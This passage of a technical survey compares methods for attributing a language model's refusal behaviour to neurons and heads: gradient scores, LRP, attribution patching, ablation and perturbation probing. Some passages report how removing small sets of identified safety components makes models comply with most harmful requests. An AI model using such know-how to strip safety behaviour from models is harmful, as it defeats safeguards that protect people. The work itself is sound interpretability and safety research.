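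Gated layers need another correction because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. For a product of 2 and 3, gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor, 12 in all, although the output is 6. The half-rule corrects this by halving the gradient at such products. Arora and colleagues prove that, without it, relevance doubles every time a path goes through a gated feed-forward layer. The relevance of a path through ten of these layers would be 1,024 times too large, which would inflate the ranking of neurons that act through many later layers.

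The rules that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use for attention freeze the attention weights, which determine how much a head takes from each token position. Relevance then flows only through the content that the head copies, so a neuron that promotes refusal by changing where a later head attends receives no relevance for that effect. This could matter for refusal, because much of the detection of harm happens in attention heads. AttnLRP, the attention-aware variant that Eswar and colleagues used, also passes relevance through the softmax, so the components that determine where a head attends receive some of it.

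Relevance patching (RelP) combines these rules with attribution patching. LRP gives each neuron a relevance $a\rho$, where the coefficient $\rho$ replaces the gradient. RelP multiplies the same coefficient by the difference in the neuron's activation between two runs. The table shows all six scores, with 0 as the reference value in the worked example.

| Score | Formula | Baseline | Sign if the neuron supports refusal | Cost | Worked example |
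|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $\partial F/\partial a$ | None | Positive if the activation is positive | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | $a\,\partial F/\partial a$ | Zero | Positive | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| Attribution patching | $(a'-a)\,\partial F/\partial a$ | Harmless prompt | Negative | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | $(a-r)\times$ average slope | Any chosen $r$ | Positive | 1 forward and 1 backward per step | 1 |
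| LRP | $a\rho$ | Zero | Positive | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 |
| RelP | $(a'-a)\rho$ | Harmless prompt | Negative | 2 forward, 1 backward | −1 |

These figures don't include memory. Liu and colleagues estimate that gradient methods use about three times as much memory as methods that only run forward passes.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. They compared the estimates from RelP and attribution patching with the effects measured by activation patching. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

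Those scores were for whole layers. Arora and colleagues scored single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on a subject-verb agreement task. About 200 neurons selected by RelP reproduced nearly all of the behaviour, and RelP needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients with ten steps. It kept this advantage when they replaced the matched sentence with a zero baseline. On a benchmark of larger components, though, RelP and a version of attribution patching that scores connections both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of integrated gradients.

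All of these tasks have a one-word answer and matched prompts. Refusal is messier, so the results are a reason to try RelP on it but don't show that it would outperform other methods. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, also use RelP's ranking only to generate hypotheses, which they test by intervention. They followed verb agreement through the training of small models and found that the neurons behind it kept changing long after performance had levelled off. If refusal develops similarly, two models that refuse equally well could rely on different numbers of neurons, depending on when training stopped.

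### Where the estimates go wrong

Saturation, the problem in the worked example, is most severe in attention. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes to its queries or keys (the vectors that determine the weights) have almost no effect, but a large change can move that weight to another token. The local slope then badly underestimates the effect of patching. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only from that point on, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For neurons, they use the activation after the nonlinearity, because $F$ is closer to linear in that value.

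The output can saturate too, if the target is a probability. If refusal and compliance were the only options, the slope of the log-probability of refusal with respect to the logit gap $F$ would be $1/(1+e^{F})$, which is about 0.018 at a gap of 4 and about 0.0000001 at a gap of 16. On a single prompt, this shrinks every neuron's score by the same factor without changing their ranking. In an average over many prompts, however, the prompts that the model refuses least firmly would dominate. Using the logit gap itself as the target avoids this problem.

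Gradient-based scores can also miss a neuron whose effects cancel. If a neuron raises $F$ by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through later layers, its true total effect is 0.2. Overestimating the indirect part by only 4% reduces the estimated total to 0.008, and the neuron drops off the list. Kramár and colleagues found neurons like this in Pythia-12B. Their method, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the estimates, so a cancellation that depends on one layer doesn't affect every estimate. It takes one backward pass per layer.

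AtP\* is attribution patching with both repairs. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts, so averaging over many pairs removes much of it. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend plain attribution patching for neurons scored on a whole set of pairs. They also advise checking the top-ranked components with actual activation patching, which takes little compute and removes false positives but doesn't find neurons that the estimate missed. To account for those, they patch random subsets of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper bound on how large a missed effect could be.

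Normalisation layers prevent gradient-times-activation scores from dividing $F$ into shares. Scaling the final residual-stream vector does not change $F$, because normalisation divides the size out again. The scores summed over the vector's entries are therefore exactly zero (apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the normalisation formula), even when refusal leads by 16 logits and the individual scores are not zero. LRP makes the scores sum to $F$ again by treating the normalisation denominator as a constant.

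Whether to freeze it depends on what the score is for. For a small ablation, the unfrozen slope is the more literal estimate because it includes the change in the vector's size. Freezing makes most sense for patching something large, such as a whole layer's output. Kramár and colleagues explain that the patched vector then usually points in a different direction but has a similar length, so a slope that includes a change in length will be wrong.

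Gemma models normalise after each step as well as before it, so a neuron's output vector changes before it reaches the residual stream. Liu and colleagues score each neuron by multiplying its change in activation by a fixed alignment between its output vector and the refusal direction. They found that in Gemma models this score picked out false positives in early layers. They corrected the score by raising and lowering each activation slightly and measuring the change in $F$. This measures a gradient numerically, although the method was designed to avoid gradients.

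The baseline is partly a matter of choice, and no change to the method will remove that choice. In the worked example, integrated gradients give 1 from a baseline of 0, 0.5 from a baseline of 0.5, and 0 from a baseline of 1.5. All three scores are correct, because each measures the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with a different value. A zero baseline captures everything a neuron does, including what it does on every prompt, while a baseline taken from a harmless prompt captures only what changes between the two prompts.

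The last problem is that averaging absolute values discards the sign. Kramár and colleagues do this so that a neuron's opposite effects on two prompts do not cancel out. This works well for finding components that matter in either direction, but for refusal it mixes neurons that promote refusal with neurons that oppose it, and ablating such a mixture can do very little. Liu and colleagues saw this when they ranked neurons by the size of their response alone and found that ablating 50 of them had less effect than ablating ten. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, ablating the ten neurons with the highest plain gradients raised the refusal gap by 31.6% rather than lowering it. An analyst can keep the sign and still avoid cancellation by ranking supporters and opponents separately and checking how often each neuron's sign changes from prompt to prompt.

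### How safety studies separate refusal from general importance

A neuron can have a large effect on refusal simply because the model needs it to produce any sensible text. Safety studies have dealt with this in several ways.

An early approach came from pruning, the removal of weights to make a model smaller. The pruning score SNIP is the absolute value of a weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to it. This is gradient times activation with a weight in place of the activation, and without the sign. Wanda, another pruning score, uses no gradient at all and multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of the input that reaches it. Eswar and colleagues extended it to a whole weight row:

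$$s_i=\sum_j |W_{ij}|\cdot \mathrm{RMS}(X_j)$$

Here $X_j$ is the input to the row's $j$-th weight, and RMS is its root mean square over the prompts. Wanda has no target, so only the choice of prompts can direct it at safety.

Wei, Huang and colleagues applied both scores to safety in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They scored the weights on safety data and again on ordinary instructions, then excluded the weights that ranked high on both. The small set that remained mattered for safety but apparently not for general usefulness. This subtraction is easy to understand, but its result depends on the cut-offs, since a weight just below the usefulness cut-off stays in the safety set. Because the scores have no sign, the set can also contain weights that oppose refusal.

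Eswar and colleagues used a graded version of the same idea in their audit, which applied LRP and integrated gradients to refusal. They took each row's rank on harmful prompts and subtracted its rank on harmless ones, along with a penalty that grew with the row's importance for predicting ordinary text.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, returned to neurons and kept the sign. They needed a ranking of refusal neurons for a method of retraining that spreads refusal over more of the network. For each harmful prompt they took a refusal as the target answer and computed $\mathcal L$, the negative log-likelihood of that text. The score of a neuron is

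$$S=\text{average over prompts and positions of }\max\!\Big(0,\,-a\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial a}\Big)$$

Because $\mathcal L$ is a negative log-probability, the term inside the brackets is the gradient of the refusal's log-probability times the neuron's activation. It is positive when silencing the neuron should make the refusal less likely, and the formula replaces negative values with zero.

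The sign excludes neurons that consistently oppose refusal. But the formula discards negative values at each position before averaging, so a neuron that promotes refusal at one token and opposes it more strongly at the next still gets a positive score. Neurons that support grammar or common phrases can also score positively, because they make fluent English more likely, including refusals. Xie and colleagues score only harmful prompts, so the formula doesn't subtract this general contribution. They include ordinary prompts in retraining, but only after the neurons have been chosen.

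Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, use gradients to search for a set of components instead of scoring each one. Every component gets a mask, a number that multiplies its output, and gradient descent adjusts all the masks together. The general objective is

$$\min_m\;\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{full}}\,\|\,p_{\text{masked}}\big)+\lambda\sum_u m_u$$

The KL divergence keeps the masked model's answers close to the full model's, and the second term rewards switching components off. Each component should be either on or off, but a hard switch has no useful gradient. The straight-through estimator gets around this by rounding each mask to 0 or 1 in the forward pass and ignoring the rounding in the backward pass.

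The search avoids some of the problems of first-order scores. It evaluates components in combination, so two neurons that back each other up no longer look useless just because the model can do without either one. It also runs the model with components actually switched off instead of extrapolating the effect from a gradient. Each search requires a training run, in this case 100 passes over 100 examples.

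Yu and colleagues trained two masks at once to separate safety from general ability. One is trained to select a small circuit that is enough for refusal, and the other a large remainder that keeps the model's other abilities without refusing. A penalty discourages overlap between the two. To test causality, they removed the components missing from the large remainder in Llama-3.1-8B, 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the feed-forward units. Harmful compliance rose from 0.8% to 96.9%, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.7% to 64.2%. Their units are outputs of weight matrices, so they correspond to weight rows rather than strictly to neurons.

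Without the rounding, harmful compliance reached only 21.1%, and accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems fell by 28.6 percentage points instead of 2.9. Removing 0.32% of the feed-forward units and no heads had nearly the full effect, but removing 8.89% of the heads and no feed-forward units raised harmful compliance to only 60.2%. On this model, at least, a search of only the feed-forward layers would have missed little.

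The small circuit is harder to interpret. It contains 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the feed-forward units, so it differs from the set that was removed. At least 2.7% of the heads were removed but are not in the circuit, and at least 0.59% of the feed-forward units are in the circuit but were not removed. The components whose removal weakens refusal can therefore differ from those that are enough to produce it, even within one search.

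Yu and colleagues call the small circuit sufficient because the model complied with no harmful requests when only that circuit was active. But a model with about 99% of its components switched off might produce nonsense, and a judge that looks only for harmful content would count nonsense as safe. They themselves attribute the low rate of harmful behaviour in one of their failed runs to the model having collapsed. Checking that the circuit produces readable refusals, and that it doesn't also refuse harmless requests, would make the case much stronger.

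### Are gradients limited to "generically important" neurons?

Liu and colleagues object to gradient methods in general. They argue that these methods find neurons that are "generically important" whatever the task, whereas perturbation probing finds the neurons that cause a particular behaviour.

The gradient of the ordinary next-token loss shows what the model needs to predict text, and does not single out safety. The score of Xie and colleagues uses the likelihood of a whole refusal, which is more specific to refusal but also rewards fluency.

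But Liu and colleagues computed gradients of $F$, the refusal score itself. A neuron that raises refusal and compliance openings equally therefore has a slope of zero, however important it is for the rest of the model's work. For a neuron in the last layer, the slope is the alignment of its output vector with the refusal direction, apart from the effect of normalisation. Perturbation probing uses this alignment as one of its two factors, so neither method is more specific than the other in this respect.

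The plain gradient and gradient times activation don't compare the harmful prompt with a harmless one. The neuron with activations of 3.0 and 3.2 contributes to refusal openings on every prompt, so gradient times activation ranks it highly, and in that sense the criticism is fair. Attribution patching multiplies the same gradient by the difference between the two activations, which is only 0.2, so most of the score disappears. Any gradient method can include this comparison.

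Eswar and colleagues provide some evidence that gradients can find rows specific to refusal. They computed attribution for ordinary text prediction and for a contrastive refusal margin. The rows that mattered most for text prediction were largely in the down matrix, while most of the rows selected for refusal were not. This separation is partly due to their penalty for general importance, not the contrast alone. Still, random rows from the same layers affected refusal far less than the selected ones, which would be hard to explain if gradients found only generally important rows.

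A contrast can still select neurons that only detect harm, but this problem comes from the prompt pairs, and perturbation probing has it too.

The experiments behind the criticism compared perturbation probing with the plain gradient, gradient times activation and integrated gradients, but not with attribution patching, the method most similar to it. Both methods multiply the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts by an estimate of how that activation affects $F$. Attribution patching gets this estimate from a backward pass, which includes paths through later layers, while perturbation probing gets it from the weights, which give only the direct path. Comparing the two would show whether the indirect paths improve the ranking or mostly add noise.

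## Perturbation-based scores

Attribution patching and perturbation probing both estimate how the refusal score $F$ would change if a neuron's activation took a different value. Measuring the change exactly requires running the model again with the new value. Even the exact result depends on the chosen value, just as a gradient score depends on its baseline.

### Ablation and activation patching

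Take again the neuron whose activation is 3.2 on a harmful prompt and 3.0 on the matched harmless one, and suppose its average over ordinary text is 1.0. If $F$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, replacing the activation on the harmful prompt has these effects:

| Method | New value | Change in $F$ | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.6 | Everything the neuron adds |
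| Mean ablation, ordinary text | 1.0 | −1.1 | What it adds beyond its usual level |
| Resample ablation, ordinary text | Varies | −1.1 on average | The same, with values that really occur |
| Patching from the harmless prompt | 3.0 | −0.1 | What it adds because the request is harmful |
| Mean ablation, harmful prompts | About 3.2 | About 0 | How this prompt differs from other harmful ones |

The claim that a neuron matters for refusal therefore means little without the replacement value.

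Zero ablation is the easiest method to describe because the neuron adds nothing. But zero isn't neutral when later layers have always received a steady contribution from that neuron. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and therefore repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average, which keeps the neuron's steady contribution. The average can still be a value the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron with an activation of 0 on nine prompts out of ten and 10 on the tenth has a mean of 1. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes the mean over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position, and compares mean ablation with optimal ablation. Optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the model's loss as low as possible, so a badly chosen constant can't explain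 the remaining damage.

Resample ablation avoids this by copying the activation from another, randomly chosen prompt, but this makes the scores noisy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 alternative prompts for each replacement and still saw large differences between them.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. If a neuron drives refusal equally strongly on every harmful prompt, replacing its activation with the mean over harmful prompts changes nothing, so the most reliable refusal neurons look irrelevant. To detect these neurons, the mean has to come from prompts that the model does not refuse.

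Activation patching from a matched harmless prompt is the most specific test, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends it over ablation in most situations. But *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the method of altering the prompt and the choice of metric can both change which components seem to matter.

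Patching can run in two directions. Noising, as Heimersheim and Nanda call it, copies harmless activations into the harmful run to test whether the neurons are necessary for refusal. Denoising copies harmful activations into the harmless run to test whether the neurons are sufficient. The two tests can give opposite results. If refusal requires two neurons together, noising either one stops it, but denoising only one does nothing. If either neuron is enough by itself, noising one does nothing because the other still works, while denoising one produces a refusal.

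Denoising can mislead in two further ways. A late neuron's activation already reflects everything that earlier components computed on the harmful prompt, so copying it into a run on a harmless prompt can produce a refusal even if much earlier components determined that refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patch can improve a logit difference just by damaging the model. On a harmless prompt $F$ is negative, and damage that brings all the logits closer together will raise it towards zero. Looking at the refusal and compliance logits separately would reveal this.

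These tests are exact, but they require one forward pass per neuron per prompt. Ablating the 350,208 neurons of Qwen3-4B one at a time on 16 prompts would take about 5.6 million forward passes.

### Backup and self-repair

The result of a single ablation can also be exact but badly misleading. Suppose two neurons support refusal with strengths $a=1$ and $b=0.9$, and only the stronger one counts, so the refusal score is $F=\max(a,b)$. Removing $a$ alone lowers $F$ from 1 to 0.9, removing $b$ alone leaves it at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. Testing the neurons one at a time would therefore suggest that they account for a tenth of the score, when together they account for all of it.

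Denoising gives the same pair very different scores. It starts from a run in which both neurons are at zero, where adding $a$ alone raises $F$ by 1 and adding $b$ alone raises it by 0.9. Gradient times activation scores $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0, so it detects the active neuron but not its backup.

The residual stream only adds contributions, but a maximum can still arise, for example if the first neuron writes $a$ and a later one writes whatever is missing, $\max(0,\,0.9-a)$. The later neuron outputs zero until the first is ablated. This example shows the difference between two effects that McGrath and colleagues define. The total effect of an ablation, which lets every later component respond, is −0.1 here. The direct effect, which holds the later components at their original values, is −1.

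*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the total change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct effect. If the logit falls by 0.1 and the direct effect falls by 1, self-repair is $-0.1-(-1)=0.9$.

When some components of a model are knocked out, others can take over their role, which researchers first saw in attention heads. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John hand someone a drink, GPT-2 small should predict "Mary" as the recipient, and a few heads called name movers copy that name to the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reports that knocking out the three main name movers lowered the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 5%, because other heads took over.

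*MURANO* (2026) tested the same three heads in two ways. Replacing each head's output with its output from an altered prompt produced the three largest harmful effects of any heads. Replacing all three outputs with their means did no harm, and the lead rose from 3.484 to 3.520. Backup may explain much of this difference, although the two tests also used different replacement values.

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, measured the backup effect. Removing the three main heads caused a drop of 0.463 logits, and removing eight known backup heads caused a drop of 0.350. Removing both groups caused a drop of 1.869, compared with the 0.813 expected if the effects simply added.

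Another interaction in the same circuit was even larger. Removing two heads that work against the correct name raised its lead by 2.270 on average. With the name movers also gone, removing the two heads raised the lead by only 0.136, because they suppress names that earlier heads have already copied and there was now little to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after the loss of the name movers to these two heads. Some of what looks like backup heads taking over is therefore a reduction in suppression.

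Self-repair isn't specific to one small model. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model that was recalling facts. The effect was strongest when they ablated middle layers. Later attention layers then contributed more and later feed-forward layers suppressed less, which together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, which had earlier been proposed as the reason models learn backup components.

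Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after removing single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. The repair was incomplete on average and very uneven, and on some tokens it more than made up for the missing head. Part of it came from individual neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where that head mattered most. In a smaller model, the neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt, and none was among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

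The final normalisation also repairs damage without any component responding. It divides the residual stream by its size, and ablation usually makes the stream smaller, so everything that remains gets larger. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for up to 30% of self-repair. The effect can hide a refusal neuron's contribution. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, a refusal gap of 16 grows by about 0.3, which would offset the loss of a neuron that had contributed 0.3. Zero ablation changes the stream's size most, so they suggest avoiding it or holding the divisor fixed during the ablation.

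None of these experiments removed refusal neurons, and a neuron is a much smaller unit than a head. They do show why a modest ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. A score based on direct effects has the opposite weakness, because it gives an active neuron full credit no matter how well the model can do without it. It also gives no credit to an inactive backup neuron.

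### Perturbation probing step by step

Perturbation probing is such a score. Liu and colleagues compute it for every neuron $n$ as follows.

1. Run the model on a harmful prompt $X$ and record the activations $a_n(X)$.
2. Run it on an altered version $\tilde X$ in which the model recognises the harm less readily, and record $a_n(\tilde X)$. The difference $\Delta a_n=a_n(\tilde X)-a_n(X)$ is the neuron's response.
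3. Compute the coupling $c_n=d_F\cdot W_{\text{down}}[:,n]$, where $d_F$ is the direction in which refusal openings gain on compliance openings. The column $W_{\text{down}}[:,n]$ is the neuron's output vector, so $c_n$ measures how much one unit of activation adds along that direction.
4. Multiply the two to get the importance, $I_n=c_n\,\Delta a_n$.

The coupling comes from the weights alone, so the measurement needs only two forward passes per prompt. A neuron scores highly only if it both responds to the alteration and writes along the refusal direction.

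The worked example below has two neurons. The contribution in each case is the coupling times the activation.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling $c$ | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Activation on the original prompt | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Activation on the altered prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contribution on the original prompt | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Contribution on the altered prompt | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Importance $I$ | −2.0 | −0.9 |
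| Direct effect of zero ablation | −2.4 | −0.6 |

Both importances are negative because both neurons supported refusal less on the altered prompt. Neuron A's score is smaller than its ablation effect, since it still contributes 0.4 after the alteration. Neuron B's score is larger than its ablation effect, because the neuron goes past zero and starts to oppose refusal. In general,

$$I_n=\underbrace{-c_n a_n(X)}_{\text{zero ablation}}+\;c_n a_n(\tilde X)$$

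so the two agree only when the neuron is silent on the altered prompt. At the extreme, a neuron like A that stayed at 3.0 on both prompts would have an importance of zero and an ablation effect of −2.4. Liu and colleagues choose neurons by how much they change and then test them mainly by removing everything they do. A closer match to the score would be to patch in the activations from the altered prompt.

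Neuron B also shows that the sign of the coupling does not indicate a neuron's role. Its coupling is negative, yet it supports refusal because its activation is negative too. Liu and colleagues use this sign to sort their 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B into 22 "gatekeepers" that promote refusal and 28 "amplifiers" that suppress compliance. But the coupling $c_n$ is the effect on refusal openings minus the effect on compliance openings, so either effect can determine its sign. Distinguishing neurons that promote refusal from those that suppress compliance would require computing a separate coupling for each set of tokens and accounting for the activation's sign.

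The formula comes from treating the change in $F$ between the two prompts as the sum of all the $I_n$. That sum leaves out the attention heads, which also write to the residual stream. If the heads write much of the refusal signal directly, the neurons' scores can be accurate and still add up to only a fraction of the change.

### How it relates to attribution patching

Perturbation probing leaves out the paths through later layers that attribution patching includes. The exact relation between the two scores follows from their definitions.

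Attribution patching, with the altered prompt as its source of new values, scores a neuron as $\Delta a_n\,\partial F/\partial a_n$. Let $v_n$ be the neuron's output vector, $h^{(\ell)}$ the residual stream just after its layer, and $h^{(L)}$ the stream after the last layer. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_n}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial h^{(L)}}\cdot\big(J_\ell\,v_n\big),\qquad J_\ell=\frac{\partial h^{(L)}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}}=\mathrm{Id}+R_\ell$$

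The identity matrix $\mathrm{Id}$ is there because the stream carries $v_n$ unchanged to the end. The matrix $R_\ell$ collects every path on which later heads and neurons read the neuron's output and respond to it. If we also ignore the final normalisation, $\partial F/\partial h^{(L)}$ is just $d_F$, and the attribution-patching score splits in two:

$$\Delta a_n\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_n}\;\approx\;\underbrace{\Delta a_n\,(d_F\cdot v_n)}_{I_n}\;+\;\underbrace{\Delta a_n\,(d_F\cdot R_\ell\,v_n)}_{\text{indirect paths}}$$

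The first term is the importance from perturbation probing, since $d_F\cdot v_n=c_n$. No components follow the neurons in the last layer, so for them the second term vanishes and the two methods differ only in how they treat the final normalisation. The normalisation's divisor rescales all scores on a prompt equally, so it doesn't affect their order. However, omitting the learned gain can change the ranking, because the gain gives the coordinates of the stream different weights.

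The two methods can give earlier neurons quite different scores. Suppose each unit of neuron A's activation raises the activation of a later neuron C by 0.5, and C has a coupling of 0.4. A's full slope is then $0.8+0.5\times0.4=1.0$, so A scores −2.5 under attribution patching and −2.0 under perturbation probing. If C changes only because A does, its activation falls by 1.25 and both methods score it at −0.5. The perturbation-probing scores add up to −2.5, the actual change in $F$, while the attribution-patching scores add up to −3.0 because they count the path through C twice.

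Which score is more useful depends on the purpose. Perturbation probing identifies the neurons that write the change into the final stream. Attribution patching estimates the effect of altering a particular neuron, which is closer to what an ablation tests. The direct score used in perturbation probing also favours late layers, because much of an early neuron's effect passes through later neurons. In Qwen3-4B, its top 50 neurons were concentrated in the last fifth of the layers. This may reflect where the model produces refusal, but the method would favour late layers anyway.

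Because the coupling is fixed, perturbation probing also predicts that noising and denoising have equal and opposite effects. It therefore cannot distinguish two neurons that are both needed for refusal from two that can replace each other. Attribution patching can in principle give different estimates for the two directions, because the gradient on the harmful prompt may differ from the gradient on the harmless one. Kramár and colleagues use the gradient from the run they intend to perturb.

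The correction that Liu and colleagues made for Gemma's extra normalisation replaces $c_n$ with a slope, which they measured by changing the activation by a small amount $\epsilon$ in each direction:

$$\frac{F(a_n+\epsilon)-F(a_n-\epsilon)}{2\epsilon}$$

As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this becomes $\partial F/\partial a_n$. The later layers run normally during the measurement, so the slope includes both normalisations and all the indirect paths. The corrected score is therefore ordinary attribution patching, with the gradient computed more slowly. It takes two forward passes per neuron, or about 700,000 per prompt in a model with as many neurons as Qwen3-4B, whereas one backward pass would give every slope. It would make sense only for a shortlist of neurons. Another option would be to keep the direct path and apply the extra normalisation's gain and divisor to the output vector, which would correct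 the coupling without including the indirect paths.

Gradient and perturbation methods are more alike than their names suggest, because both scores contain a slope. Perturbation probing can read its slope from the weights only because the direct path is almost linear. It still has practical advantages. It runs on models with heavily rounded weights, and Liu and colleagues estimate that a 72-billion-parameter model would need two GPUs, compared with at least 11 for integrated gradients.

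Leaving out the indirect paths may help when the gradient estimates them badly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of attribution patching's error to nonlinear responses in the later network. They measured the curvature of $F$ through the whole network at 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Perturbation probing avoids this error by ignoring the later network, but it also misses any real effect that passes through that part of the network.

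Zhang and Wang keep the indirect paths and check how reliable each estimate is. For one neuron, the leading error term of attribution patching is $\tfrac12(\Delta a)^2\,\partial^2F/\partial a^2$. Dividing its size by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. If the estimate is −2.5 and the error term is 0.25, the score is 0.1 and the estimate is probably sound. A score near 1 means that the true effect could have the opposite sign. Computing the error term takes one extra backward pass, and adding it to the estimate corrects most of the error when the change in activation is small. For larger changes, Zhang and Wang split the correction into several steps, which reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

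### A signed score with an unsigned ranking

Liu and colleagues call $I_n$ signed importance and criticise unsigned rankings, but their published algorithm combines the prompts by taking a root mean square,

$$I_n=\sqrt{\tfrac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(c_n\,\Delta a_{n,k}\big)^2}$$

over $K$ prompts, and then ranks by absolute value. Squaring removes the sign. Consider three neurons measured on two prompts, with scores of −1 and −1, +1 and +1, and −1 and +1. They support refusal, oppose it and do a bit of each, yet all three get an importance of 1 and rank equally.

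The coupling adds a weight, so a neuron that responds strongly but writes nothing along $d_F$ drops out of the ranking. This improves on ranking by response size alone, but it doesn't separate supporting neurons from opposing ones.

On Qwen3-4B this seems to have done little harm. The 20 highest-ranked neurons that Liu and colleagues list all have negative scores, as expected when the altered prompt mostly weakens refusal. A root mean square can't be negative, so they must have kept or restored the sign somewhere outside the published algorithm, and anyone repeating the analysis should check the code. The harm may be greater in other models. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, ablating the top ten neurons raised the refusal gap by 4.5%, as would happen if the list contained neurons that suppress refusal.

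### Testing whether the effects add

Ranking neurons one by one works best if their effects add. Liu and colleagues tested this by ablating neurons singly and in pairs. For neurons $i$ and $j$ they computed the violation

$$\epsilon_{ij}=\frac{|\Delta F_{ij}-\Delta F_i-\Delta F_j|}{|\Delta F_{ij}|}$$

where $\Delta F_{ij}$ is the effect of ablating both. A value of 0 means that the effects add exactly. The backup pair from earlier has a violation of 0.9, and the main and backup name movers in Erramilli's experiment come to about 0.56.

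The team tested all 105 pairs among the top 15 neurons in each of four models:

| Model | Mean size of a single neuron's effect | Violation within a layer | Violation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.559 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.028 | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Liu and colleagues treat the large values in the last two rows as noise, because the single effects there were too small to measure. The test therefore gives usable results for only two of the four models.

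The two columns for Llama-3.1-8B differ because neurons in the same layer receive the same input, so ablating one cannot change the activation of another. A neuron in a later layer receives a stream that the earlier one has altered, so its activation may change. Liu and colleagues describe additivity within a layer as exact, which is too strong, because later layers and the final normalisation can still respond nonlinearly to the neurons' combined output, as in the earlier example where $F=\min(a_1+a_2,1)$. Seven of the 15 Llama neurons were in the last layer, where only the normalisation follows, so many of the within-layer pairs had little opportunity to interact.

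The very low figures for Qwen3-4B are also partly due to the choice of pairs, which was limited to those where at least one neuron had an effect above 0.5. If one neuron has an effect of 1.0 and the other 0.01, the violation will be close to zero even if removing the first doubles the effect of the second. The Llama figures have no such filter, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

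Small violations of additivity between pairs can also add up in a larger set. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs. Suppose each neuron has the same effect $e$ and the interaction in each pair is 2% of the pair's joint effect, or $0.04e$. If all the interactions had the same sign, they would total $49e$, about as much as the $50e$ that the neurons contribute individually. Whether additivity holds for the whole set therefore depends on whether the interactions cancel.

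In Qwen3-4B, the effects of ablating individual neurons mostly seem to add up. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues predicted the effect of ablating all 50 neurons together by summing $-c_n a_n$, then compared it with the measured change in the unnormalised stream along $d_F$. Across 16 prompts, the prediction averaged −38.5 and the measurement −37.9, with a correlation of 0.97. This is more convincing than the pair tests because the measured value includes every indirect path and interaction up to the final normalisation. When they ablated the neurons with positive and negative couplings as two groups, the joint effect was within 12.6% of the sum, so interactions were noticeably larger between groups than between single neurons.

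The same prediction was less accurate for Llama-3.2-3B. The measured change exceeded it by 11% for 50 neurons, 22% for 200 and 37% for 1,000, so something beyond the direct paths contributes. Direct pair tests didn't identify it. Across 184 pairs, the summed interactions correlated at only 0.20 with the remaining error on each prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues cite companion work suggesting that attention heads carry signals between the feed-forward layers. A gradient includes this kind of path, but perturbation probing leaves it out.

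Erramilli's study provides separate evidence that refusal can be close to additive in Qwen-2.5-7B. Erramilli pushed the residual stream along harmful-versus-harmless directions at eight layers, in many combinations, and fitted an additive model that predicts a refusal margin from the individual pushes. The model explained 98.3% of the variance on new combinations and new prompts, and adding all 28 pairwise interactions between layers did not detectably improve it. However, these were moderate pushes along whole directions, so they would probably not reveal a backup that acts only when a neuron is completely removed.

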